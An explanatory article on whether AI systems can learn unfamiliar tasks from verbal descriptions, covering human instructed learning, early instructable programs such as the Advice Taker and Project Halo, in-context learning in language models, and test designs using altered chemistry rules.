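# Learning new tasks from verbal instruction: whether AI systems can take on unfamiliar problem types when told what to consider

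## What it means to learn a task by being told

Learning from verbal instruction means becoming able to do a new kind of task from a description in words, without first studying solved examples or practising. People do this when they read the rules of a board game and then play, or cook a new dish from a recipe. In artificial intelligence, the question is how far a program can do the same. Today it mostly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organic chemistry is a convenient example, because someone who knows none of it can read a few pages of an introduction and then work out an answer that those pages do not give.

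One example is a beginner's chapter on alkenes, which are molecules with a double bond between two carbon atoms. When hydrogen bromide (HBr) reacts with an alkene, the double bond opens, and the hydrogen attaches to one of the two carbons and the bromine to the other. If the two carbons differ, there are two possible products. KPU Pressbooks' *10.2 Reactions of Alkenes*, from an open university textbook, gives Markovnikov's rule for choosing between them: the hydrogen goes to the double-bond carbon that already has more hydrogens.

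The exercise is to predict what propene and HBr give. Propene is a chain of three carbons with a double bond at one end. The end carbon of that bond carries two hydrogens and the middle carbon carries one, so the new hydrogen goes to the end carbon and the bromine goes to the middle one. The product is 2-bromopropane, which has bromine on the second carbon. Chemguide's *The Reaction Between Unsymmetrical Alkenes and the Hydrogen Halides* gives the same product.

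### What a description supplies and what the learner brings

Even this small problem draws on several kinds of content:

- concepts, such as "alkene" and "double bond"
- facts, such as how many hydrogens each carbon in propene carries
- a rule, here Markovnikov's
- a procedure: find the double bond, count the hydrogens on each side, place the hydrogen, place the bromine, name the result
- a goal, which is to name the main product rather than every product one could draw
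- what to attend to, which is the hydrogens on those two carbons and also whether the flask contains any peroxide

Peroxide reverses the answer because it makes HBr react by a different mechanism, in which the bromine attaches first and propene gives 1-bromopropane instead. According to KPU Pressbooks, this happens with HBr but not with hydrogen chloride or hydrogen iodide. A reader who knows the rule but not this exception will get the wrong product even when applying the rule correctly.

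Knowing what to attend to can be most of what a task requires. *The Biological Basis of Rapid Instructed Task Learning* (Cole, 2009) describes a 1987 study by Biederman and Shiffrar of people who sort day-old chicks by sex for the poultry industry. These workers usually learn the skill over several years and many thousands of chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar told students which relationships to look for, and within minutes the students performed as well as the experts.

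Descriptions can also contain reasons. In the ordinary reaction, the hydrogen attaches first and leaves the other carbon with a positive charge, and the main product comes from whichever of the two possible charged intermediates is more stable. The textbook warns students that they will soon mix up memorised outcomes. Memorising Markovnikov's rule is also not enough for one of its exercises, which asks students to explain both products of the reaction between HBr and 3-methyl-1-butene, since the rule alone predicts only one.

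Instructions help only a reader who already has some relevant abilities. The propene problem takes enough English to parse the rule, enough arithmetic to compare two with one, and the ability to combine a rule, a fact and a naming convention in the right order. Combining them seems to be a separate ability from understanding the words, though it is easy to overlook because it feels like part of understanding. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, review older studies of patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front and side of the brain. These patients had normal language and seemed to understand and remember their instructions, yet they were profoundly unable to carry them out. Cole accordingly splits the process into four steps, any of which a learner can fail: interpreting the instructions, integrating the pieces into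 one complete "task set", holding it in mind, and applying it to a first case.

### Being told, being shown and finding out

The usual alternative to describing a task is to demonstrate it with a solved example, which pairs an input with its correct output. Demonstrations leave the learner to guess which feature of the example mattered. Cole and colleagues illustrate this with the task "lift the red items". Someone who watches a teacher lift a red dotted hat and then a red dotted shirt may conclude that the task is about red dotted clothes. The teacher could rule out the dots by lifting a red striped shoe and the clothes by lifting a red striped ball, but the four-word instruction would have made both examples unnecessary.

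Verbal instruction also has a weakness, because the teacher has to guess what the learner lacks. In *Show or Tell?*, an experiment from 2020, teachers conveyed the value of different objects either by acting or by explaining in a chat. Demonstration was robust but unspecific. Language conveyed more precise information when it worked, but it depended on context that teacher and learner shared. Many of the teachers who explained in words named the most valuable objects straight away ("pink circles") and mentioned that triangles were worthless only later, if at all. A chemistry chapter that omits peroxides likewise leaves out information the learner may need.

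Learning by trial and error requires feedback but no teacher, and it is slow. Cole and colleagues describe it as a search among possible tasks. If there are 16 candidate tasks, each pairing something the learner might see with an action it might take, finding the right one can take up to 16 attempts. A learner told to "point left when you see a hollow diamond" needs only one.

Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, compared these routes using brain scans. Their 80 participants learned which of four buttons went with each of four pictures, in some blocks from instruction, in others by trying buttons, and in others by watching right and wrong attempts with feedback. When participants received the instruction but pressed nothing, scans of their motor cortex already carried information about the individual picture-button rules, which Fregni and colleagues take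 as a sign of covert preparation for action. Most of the regions examined also represented a rule consistently from learning to later use, however the person had learned it. So people may learn much the same thing by all three routes, but faster and without wrong attempts when they are instructed.

### How a language model uses a description

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the network on a vast body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, so, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, a model does not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense while it generates text.

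The context does vary. It is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. From the context, the network computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks one fragment, appends it to the context and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. With the alkene chapter in the context, the same weights operate on different input, so the activity inside the network differs and the answer to the propene question may too. Removing the chapter leaves the model exactly as it was before the chapter was added.

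Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model does a task better because of descriptions or demonstrations in its context, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, supplied the standard vocabulary. It tested the model "few-shot", with as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100), "one-shot", with a single demonstration, and "zero-shot", with only an instruction in ordinary language. The zero-shot setting is the closest to the chemistry reader's. Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, but few-shot scores rose faster, so at that time greater size helped more when the model had demonstrations than when it had only an instruction. Much of the later zero-shot progress came from instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks stated in words.

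Whether zero-shot performance counts as learning is partly a matter of definition. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, holds that zero-shot prompting involves no learning in the traditional sense, and suggests viewing in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, draw the line much more widely. They start from tasks in which a system makes a series of predictions, and they measure error by a quantity called loss, where lower is better. Any such task can give rise to in-context learning, on their account, if the best possible predictor does better with the earlier material than without it:

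$$\text{expected loss}(\text{all observations so far}) < \text{expected loss}(\text{current observation and time only})$$

Following a written instruction meets this condition, as do learning from demonstrations and even working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues also note that a task description alone sometimes works nearly as well as a set of demonstrations, and that combining the two often works better still. The wide definition seems more useful for studying instruction, since it includes both a chapter and a list of solved problems as ways of conveying the same task. But it leaves open whether the model learned something from the context or only recalled what it already knew.

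### The human standard

Cognitive scientists call what the chemistry reader does rapid instructed task learning. Cole and colleagues define it as learning a novel rule or task from instructions, typically well enough to perform it on the first trial. They insist on the first trial because by the second the learner has had some practice. The ability is awkward to measure because each task is new only once, so experimenters build many different tasks from a small set of parts and pool the results.

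Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, combined 12 rules of three types into tasks. Four rules concerned meaning (is it sweet, loud, soft or green?), four concerned the decision (for instance, is the answer the same for both words?), and four named a finger. Each task used one rule of each type, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. In the task "sweet, same, left index", a participant who sees "grape" and "apple" judges that both are sweet, so the answers match, and presses with the left index finger. Fourteen people practised four of the tasks for two hours. Those four tasks used every rule once. In the scanner, participants then did the other 60 tasks for the first time, with each rule on screen for less than a second. They were 92% accurate on the novel tasks and 93% on the practised ones.

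The participants already knew the 12 rules, and only the combinations were new. Knowing the rules made a difference in a separate group of 28 people, who worked under tighter time limits. Before they had practised the rules, they got only 58% right on first trials, where guessing between the two fingers of the correct hand would give about 50%. After practice, they got 71% right on the first trials of new combinations. The groups were small and the gain was barely statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, people seem to do these new tasks by quickly recombining familiar parts, and it would be odd to demand more than that of a machine.

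Other primates are much less able than people to learn a task by being told. According to Cole and colleagues, a macaque needs weeks or months to learn to respond when two stimuli in a row match, a task that a person picks up from one sentence. (Macaques can learn very simple pairings of object and response in about five trials.) Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, carried out novel spoken requests such as "Knife the sweet potatoes" with 74% accuracy, about the level of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes macaques that had trained on three tasks with shared components, and whose brains represented those components in a common form across the tasks. Monkeys may therefore have the necessary components but seem to lack a way for someone else to combine them using words.

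In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) proposes that evolution did for people what instruction tuning does for language models. On this view, humans inherit a bias towards treating language as a guide to action because groups whose members could teach skills through language did better. As evidence, Kumar notes that children copy even the pointless steps of an adult's demonstration, while chimpanzees skip them, and that dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, presumably as a result of domestication.

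This position paper reports no new experiments. Its evidence fits the proposal, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, in which people have language and a large prefrontal cortex and spend their childhood being told what to do. That childhood would be a fair analogue of instruction tuning, with no special inherited bias required. Kumar does offer predictions that could count against the proposal if they failed. Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex while someone receives an instruction should impair new tasks but spare well-learned ones, and the bias should appear early in toddlers. Only the toddler prediction bears much on whether the bias is innate.

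### Performing a task and learning it from the description

Suppose a language model reads the alkene chapter and answers "2-bromopropane". That is enough for a student who wants the answer, but it is very weak evidence that the model learned from the chapter, because Markovnikov's rule appears in many textbooks and was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data.

The worry extends beyond famous rules. Lampinen and colleagues point to experiments in which models performed a task accurately even though the demonstrations in the prompt had random answers. Models can also improve substantially when the prompt contains only example problems with no solutions. In neither case could the models have learned the correct method from answers in the prompt. More likely, the examples indicated which familiar task was wanted, and the models used what they had learned about it in training. A written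 description can likewise indicate a task the model already knows.

The obvious check is to ask the model the propene question again without the chapter, as a no-text control. If the model still gets it right, the chapter was not needed. If it fails, the chapter helped, though perhaps only by reminding the model of what it had already learned. Distinguishing a reminder from new learning requires material the model cannot have seen, such as a chapter on deliberately altered chemistry. A model may also have a complete description of a task and, like the patients with prefrontal damage, be unable to turn it into correct action. Testing therefore has to establish separately whether the system can perform the task and whether the description made it able to.

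## Earlier programs that were told what to do

Decades before language models, researchers tried to build programs that people could instruct in words. These programs usually had separate stages for handling language, storing background knowledge, and choosing actions. This makes it fairly easy to see where each program failed, which is much harder with a single large network. Often a person did the most difficult stage by hand.

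### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". The instructor would need to know little about how the program worked or what information it already had. McCarthy ultimately wanted programs that learned from experience, but he thought they would first have to be capable of being told things. A draughts program of the time could adjust the weights of factors its programmer had listed, but no existing method could discover an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy thought a machine could find such a principle only if it could represent it fairly simply, and the only way he knew to express abstractions was in language.

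Programmers normally instruct a machine with a sequence of commands, whereas people mostly instruct each other with facts about the situation, plus a few commands that state the goal. McCarthy granted that commands run faster and require no earlier knowledge in the machine. But a fact can combine with those already in the program, and it has consequences that nobody needs to spell out. Facts also depend less on the program's current state, so the instructor needs to know less about it. Their order matters less too, so the instructor can add afterthoughts, such as the peroxide exception to Markovnikov's rule. Someone who had taught the rule as a list of commands would have to find the right place in the list to insert the exception.

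McCarthy's worked example concerns a person who is sitting at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to get to the airport. He wrote out 16 numbered premises in a logical notation:

- where things are, such as `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)` and `at(airport, county)`, with a rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z
- facts and rules about travel: the home is walkable and the county is drivable, a person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and a person who is at the car can drive it between two places in a drivable area
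- the effect of travel, which is that someone who has gone to a place is then at that place
- the goal, `want(at(I, airport))`
- general rules about action, including one that chains two actions together and one that says to do the first step of a plan if the plan leads to something wanted

From these the program would deduce that the person can walk from the desk to the car, and that someone at the car can drive from home to the airport. It would then combine the two steps into a plan for getting to the airport. The last of the eight deduced lines is `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. The program would treat a conclusion of this form as a command and carry it out.

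McCarthy deliberately left "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" out of the premises, because a machine that needed such a sentence would need one for every pair of places in the county, and people clearly do not remember all of those. The program had to derive that fact from more general knowledge.

McCarthy had only a partial answer to how the program would pick those 16 premises out of its memory. He suggested that it start from the goal and look up the facts filed under it. If it found nothing under "want to be at the airport", it would try the more general "want to be somewhere", where it would find the rules about travel. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the record of the debate that followed, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the decisive problem. He doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe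 into relevant and irrelevant ones. He also complained that the example ignored the time of the flight and the option of calling a taxi. McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose, that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the simple version, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

The complaint about taxis seems unfair to a toy example, but the complaint about relevance seems fair, because sixteen premises that a person has picked out for the problem already contain much of the solution. McCarthy had also not started programming the Advice Taker. Its instructions would have been in logic, so someone would have had to translate them from English.

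### From puzzles and card games to executable steps

John Hayes and Herbert Simon's program UNDERSTAND (1974) took as input the written English instructions for a puzzle, such as one about a tea ceremony in which a host and two guests pass tasks to each other under strict rules. One part of the program analysed the sentences and extracted the objects and relations in them. Another part used these to build a representation of the problem, with a starting situation, a goal and the legal moves. UNDERSTAND produced this representation as output, and a general problem-solving program could then search it for a solution. Puzzles suit this approach because the text states nearly everything the solver needs, whereas a chemistry chapter leaves much more unstated.

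A puzzle's instructions also specify the legal moves, whereas advice often doesn't correspond to any move. Jack Mostow worked on this problem using the card game Hearts. In each round, or trick, every player plays one card, and the highest card of the suit played first takes the trick. Some cards carry penalty points, so a beginner might be told to "avoid taking points". Any human player understands this advice, but it doesn't specify which card to play.

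Mostow's program FOO (short for First Operational Operationaliser) converted such advice into steps that a computer could execute, a little as present-day agents turn a description into a program. Cardiff University's *Example Learning System*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the first stages. A person had to begin by rewriting the advice as an expression in the programming language LISP:

`(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`

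FOO then replaced the terms with their definitions. "Avoid" became a goal of making sure that something does not happen during an event, and "trick" became a sequence in which each player plays a card and the winner takes them all. The advice now amounted to "make sure that I take no points while everyone plays a card and the winner takes the trick". This was more explicit, but a player still couldn't use it, because they have to choose a card before knowing how the trick will turn out. Through further transformations, FOO analyzed how the player could come to take points and eventually produced a usable rule: when following suit in a trick that might contain points, play a low card.

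*Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) called this conversion operationalization and defined it as turning a well-defined expression that a machine cannot execute into one that it can. This is separate from translating the English, and it can be hard even when the meaning is clear. Mostow's later *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (1983) gives the example "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". Nobody can follow this literally because the opponents' cards are hidden, so a player has to guess from something observable, such as the cards played so far. Mostow's newer program, BAR, could convert the same advice in very different ways, but it still needed a person to interact with it. Even when every piece of advice is executable, two pieces may call for different cards, with no indication of which to follow.

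### Instructo-Soar and the patient tutor

A learner can get around these gaps by asking for instructions. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program built for a robotic setting with tables, buttons and blocks. It took instructions in simple English during a task and asked for more whenever it got stuck. It produced general rules that let it do the task again without help.

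In one session, the instructor told the agent to push a green button. The agent did not know that action, so it asked how to do it, and the instructor told it to move to the grey table and then above the button. The agent could not get above the button from where it was, so it asked again. The instructor told it to raise its arm, and the agent then worked out the rest of that step. Finally, the instructor told it to move down and said that the task was finished.

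Memorising those steps would have taught the agent very little. Huffman and Laird give the example of teaching an agent to hold an office door open. The instructor tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A learner that only records these steps will look for a red block every time. Any object would do if it were heavy enough, say over five pounds, but the instructor never mentioned weight.

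Instructo-Soar dealt with this by trying to explain each instruction to itself:

1. It took the current situation, the goal and the instructed step.
2. It used what it already knew to try to prove that the step led towards the goal.
3. It kept the features of the situation that the proof needed and dropped the others.
4. It stored the result as a rule for similar situations.

This method can learn a general rule from one example, but only if the agent already knows enough to complete the proof. An agent that knows nothing about weight and friction cannot work out why the block holds the door. When a proof failed, Instructo-Soar could postpone it, guess the missing piece, ask about it, or use a weaker kind of learning. For example, when told "to turn on the light, push the button", it asked whether pushing the button caused the light to come on.

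The system let the instructor teach a large task as one long sequence or break it into subtasks, and use a command before explaining it. Huffman and Laird calculated that, for a procedure with seven basic actions, this flexibility allowed more than 400 different sequences of instructions. The agent also accepted conditional instructions such as "if the light is off then turn it on". These matter in practice because instructors also refer to situations other than the current one. In a record of a student learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of the 508 instructions did so.

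Huffman and Laird acknowledged several limitations. They had not worked on language understanding and used fairly standard methods that covered just enough English to demonstrate the rest of the system. The instructor could not interrupt, and the agent could not correct false knowledge. The agent noticed a gap in its knowledge only when it got stuck, so it would never ask about a method that worked but was inefficient. It would also have learned poorly from a textbook chapter, because it needed answers to its questions.

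### Reading the manual of Civilization II

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011) describes a program that learned from a text its designers had not written for it. The program played the strategy game Civilization II and used the game's official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. The manual gives advice, such as building cities on grassland with a river running through it, but does not cover every position. A player controls about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, which gives roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn.

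Without a manual, such a player works by simulation. Before each real move it plays out 500 short continuations of the game, each 20 steps long, and checks the score at the end of each. It uses these scores to improve a function that estimates how good an action is in a given state, and then makes the move that did best on average. Branavan and colleagues added the text to this function. For a state $s$, a possible action $a$ and the manual $d$, a small neural network first picked the sentence $y$ that seemed most relevant:

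$$p(y \mid s, a, d) \propto e^{\,u \cdot \phi(y, s, a, d)}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features, including overlaps between the words of the sentence and the game's own labels, and $u$ is a list of learned weights. The network then labelled each word of that sentence as describing an action, a state, or neither. Finally, it combined these words with facts about the position and the action. For example, one combination is that the action is to build a city, the square has a river, and the sentence contains "build", "city" and "river". The network learned all its weights from the scores in the simulated games, without being told which sentences were relevant or what the words meant.

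Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012), in a longer article with the same title, reported these results against the game's built-in opponent:

| Player | Wins within 100 steps | Wins in full games |
|---|---|---|
| With the manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| With the manual's words in random order | 40.3% | not reported |
| Similar network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Simpler model, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |

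The 2011 paper had reported higher win rates for full games, 78.8% with the manual and 62.2% for the similar network without it. A bug had inflated every method's win rate by making the game crash more often when the player was losing.

The manual clearly helped, though probably less than the comparison of 65.4% with 31.5% suggests. In the shorter test, a scrambled manual produced about half of the gain over the similar network without text, and putting the words in their proper order added about 13 percentage points. Branavan and colleagues treat the scrambled version as having no access to textual information. That may be slightly too strong, because the scrambled document still contains words like "river" and "city", and some associations with single words could survive.

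The player's understanding of the text was shallow. When Branavan and colleagues mixed the manual with as many sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the player picked a sentence from the manual only 71.8% of the time. The figure was 94.2% in the first 25 steps, which fits the manual's focus on how to begin. A version that stopped using the text after 50 steps won just as often within 100 steps as one that used it throughout. The player also needed 500 simulated continuations before every move to connect the words to the game, whereas a person who reads "build your city by a river" can act on it at once.

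### Seventy pages of chemistry

Project Halo came closest to the case of the chemistry student. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, funded it in the hope of building a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. The pilot began in 2002. Vulcan chose about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, covering how to calculate the quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. It gave three teams four months to build systems that could answer new questions like those on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high school students take for college credit.

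None of the systems read the textbook. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes how a team from SRI International, the University of Texas and Boeing got its contents into a computer. Chemists spent about 6 person-months condensing the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws. Specialists in knowledge representation spent 4 person-months designing a way to express chemical equations, reactions and solutions. Knowledge engineers then spent 15 person-months encoding about 150 laws and 65 terms in a formal language, and writing templates for English explanations took another 3. The total was 28 person-months, or about two and a half pages per person per month. The team also reused earlier work, which it estimated made up 10–20% of the finished knowledge base.

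The system used this knowledge to work out what happens when solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide mix, a question whose answer nobody had encoded. It classified both as ionic compounds and so applied a law that the positive part of each compound combines with the negative part of the other. This gave nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate. It then looked up nickel hydroxide in an encoded solubility table, found that it does not dissolve in water, and concluded that it would form a solid.

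The exam had 100 questions, many in several parts, worth 168 points. Teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their systems' formal languages, and a panel checked that the translations had not added or removed information. Three chemists then graded the answers and, separately, the explanations.

| Team | Correct answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, Texas and Boeing | 49% | 36% |
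| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues estimate that 49% corresponds to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for course credit at some good universities. The comparison is rough because the exam covered only part of the usual syllabus. Their system got 70% on multiple-choice questions but 35% on free-form ones, which Vulcan had designed to push the systems beyond their abilities.

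The errors were often in the encoded knowledge. Knowledge engineers who knew little chemistry sometimes misunderstood the chemists. For example, they entered the claim that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist knows is false. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation involved a solution, but one exam question was about a chemical heated to 300°C. Other failures came from the system's reasoning. The system could not explain the difference between the two 3s in 3HNO₃, although it represented them differently, because it had no way to reason about differences between its own concepts.

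Encoding the material cost $10,000 per page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million to encode, and the result would still contain the engineers' misunderstandings. In *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* (2004), the Texas group described text and diagrams as "largely useless for automated reasoning" and hoped that chemists would eventually encode their own field with better tools.

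Jennifer Wei, David Duvenaud and Alán Aspuru-Guzik at Harvard avoided much of this work by training a neural network on a large number of example reactions of alkenes and alkyl halides, Chemistry World reported in 2016. The network predicted which type of reaction would happen, and a hand-written transformation rule for that type then produced the products. The system got 80% of the questions right on two problems that the group had selected from a popular organic chemistry textbook. It only predicted the outcomes of reactions in a narrow area, while the Halo systems had to deal with many kinds of question and explain their answers, so this score does not mean that it was better at chemistry than they were.

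The network learned to recognise reaction types entirely from examples. Its developers could not simply tell it that peroxide reverses the addition of HBr. *Chemistry World* described it as learning chemistry "just like a human", although a human student would also learn from written explanations. To add a new reaction type, the group would need more examples and another transformation rule, though Wei hoped that later versions could do without such rules.

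### Where each program got stuck

The Advice Taker's main obstacle was background knowledge, especially finding the relevant part of it. Halo's programs had a related problem. They could reason fairly well once they had the right facts, but people had to read the book, work out what it left unstated and write all of it down. UNDERSTAND could turn English into a problem representation because puzzles need so little background knowledge, so the need for more of it kept the program from harder subjects.

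FOO had trouble turning advice into action, even after a person had translated the English for it. Instructo-Soar made progress on that step, but it needed simple sentences and a tutor to supply missing knowledge. For the program that played Civilization II, the main difficulty was understanding the language. It had to learn what the words referred to by playing, and it learned associations rather than the full meaning of a sentence. The Harvard network received no instructions, so it was limited by the supply of examples and the hand-written rules that turned its predictions into products.

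Language models change the first two of these steps the most, because pretraining gives them a command of English and a huge amount of background knowledge that nobody has to encode. But pretraining also makes it much harder to say what a model knew beforehand. Halo's teams could list every law in their systems on the day of the exam, so when a system answered a new question, they knew which pages the answer had come from.

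## How to tell a new task from a familiar one

Real organic chemistry is a poor test of whether a language model can learn from a description, because the description was almost certainly in its training data. Markovnikov's rule, for example, appears in textbooks, and many answer keys, lecture notes and homework threads on the web apply it to molecules such as propene and butene.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* that current models have learned from so many physics textbooks, exam problems and papers that a correct answer doesn't show whether a model worked something out or repeated a memorised conclusion. A bigger exam on the same subject has the same problem. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *DiscoverPhysics* and built 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. However, models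 have to discover those laws by experiment, so the worlds do not test learning from instruction.

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, appear in the training data. A developer can search for exact copies of a test question and remove them. Close variants are much harder to deal with, because training data that lacks a question about one particular alkene still contains the same question about dozens of others.

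### Degrees of novelty

For someone who has read the alkene chapter, a task may involve:

- new wording, such as the propene question with the molecule described rather than named
- a new problem of a known type, such as the same question about an alkene that the chapter never mentions
- a new combination of known steps, such as turning 2-bromopropane into 1-bromopropane by removing HBr to get propene and then adding it back with peroxide present
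- new rules, such as a chemistry in which carbon makes three bonds instead of four
- a new kind of reasoning, such as working backwards from a product to every route that could have led to it, for a student who has only ever predicted products

Whether a task is new depends on the learner. A language model has probably been trained on worked examples of every task on this list except the altered chemistry. That is also the only task here that requires a description, since someone who already knows chemistry can do the others without one.

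These degrees do not rank tasks by difficulty. In May 2026, a model solved an extremely hard problem of a known type. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. Many papers followed but brought little improvement, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

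The grid construction relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists already knew the tools that the proof needed, but their relevance to this problem was a great surprise. The disproof was therefore also a new combination of known steps, which is strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat solutions they have read. It is much weaker evidence about learning from a description, because the problem takes one sentence to state and the model already had the mathematics. Zhang groups the disproof with other work in which people supply the theoretical framework and the AI system searches or proves results within it.

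A current model can also fail at a task whose rules are completely familiar. In a retrograde chess puzzle, the solver sees a position and works out how a game could have reached it, which means distinguishing what might have happened from what must have happened. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra High 12 such tasks, twice each. The model failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. In failed attempts, it rejected legal histories and treated temporary obstructions as permanent.

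Pricope suspects that the web contains too few worked explanations of such reasoning. But the puzzles may just be hard, since they are a specialist pursuit even among good chess players. Either way, a test of learning from text should probably change the rules and keep the kind of reasoning familiar, because if both change, nobody can tell which one caused a failure.

### Writing material that a model has not read

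*CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks depend on long documents, uses three kinds of new material: invented content, altered versions of something known, and obscure or very recent content. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) includes invented material such as a legal system for a fictional country and a programming language with its own syntax. No model can have read such material beforehand. But its author has to anticipate everything a reader will need, whereas people have usually found the gaps in real rules by using them. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a test built on generated strategy games, 32 rulebooks left out a detail that the game software settled, such as which card a player loses in a forced discard. A model that guesses such a detail wrong has not failed to learn the rules, though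 the omissions made little difference to the rankings in that test. Invented material can also resemble real material. A fictional country's contract law will probably be similar to a real one, so a model can guess parts of it.

Altering known material takes less work, and the unaltered version provides a comparison. But the model has to set aside the old rule as well as learn the new one, while a person new to chemistry has no old rule to set aside. Alterations also have consequences that an author may overlook. If carbon makes only three bonds, carbon dioxide cannot exist in its usual form, because its carbon needs four, so a question about burning propene no longer has an obvious answer. A model may also mistake the alteration for a typing error and correct it.

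Obscure or recent content is real, so it is usually coherent. But it is hard to be sure that the developer left it out of pretraining, and next year's models may well be trained on it. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that 277 of *CL-bench*'s 500 documents are public, another 36 are modified public documents, 184 are fictional and 3 are unclear. The baseline model in that study scored 9.0% on public documents and 17.5% on fictional ones. The public tasks may be harder, but these scores give no sign that familiarity with the public documents helped the model.

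### Measuring what the description adds

The no-text control, which repeats the questions without the description, makes it possible to measure how much the description adds:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score with the description} - \text{score without it}$$

If a model scores 80% with the chapter and 75% without it, the chapter contributed 5 points. On *CL-bench*, GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks when the documents were removed, so nearly all of a model's score on that benchmark comes from having the documents.

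On this measure, a model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points, even if it would have learned much from the chapter had it not known the material. Text can also affect a score for reasons unrelated to what it teaches. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which six models were given an unrelated passage before a question and, in over 60% of cases, disregarded the answer they had learned in training. Testers could check for this effect by adding a run with an irrelevant text of the same length as the chapter.

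A task with altered chemistry rules avoids the ceiling. Suppose that in the description, each carbon forms $v$ bonds and each hydrogen forms one, and the task is to find how many hydrogens a straight chain of $n$ carbons holds if all its bonds are single.

1. The $n$ carbons have $vn$ places for bonds between them.
2. The chain has $n - 1$ bonds between neighbouring carbons, and each uses up two places, one on each carbon.
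3. Hydrogens fill all the places that remain.

$$\text{hydrogens} = vn - 2(n - 1)$$

For a chain of five carbons with the usual four bonds each, the formula gives 20 − 8 = 12 hydrogens, as in pentane. With three bonds each, it gives 15 − 8 = 7. A model told that $v = 3$ has used the text if it answers 7 and recalled real chemistry if it answers 12. Any other answer suggests that it misread the rule or made an arithmetic mistake. The recalled and correct answers always differ by $n$, the number of carbons, so a tester can write many such items by changing the length of the chain.

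Even this item is not entirely new. Nitrogen makes three bonds, so a model might reach 7 by treating the altered carbon as nitrogen. It would still need the text to identify this as the right approach.

The scores in the next table are invented to show how to read results of this kind. All are percentages, and the last column gives the share of altered items on which the model gave the real-world answer even though it had the text.

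| Invented model | Real chemistry, no text | Real chemistry, with text | Altered, no text | Altered, with text | Real-world answer despite the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 97 | 1 | 90 | 4 |
| B | 96 | 97 | 1 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 1 | 35 | 8 |

Models A and B each gain 1 point on real chemistry. On altered chemistry, A gains 89 points and B gains 34, so A can learn from the text, while B mostly falls back on what it knew. Model C also gains 34 points on the altered items, but it rarely gives the old answer, so it more likely has trouble understanding the rule or applying it. C's 30-point gain on real chemistry is ambiguous, because C may have learned something new from the chapter or only been reminded of what it knew.

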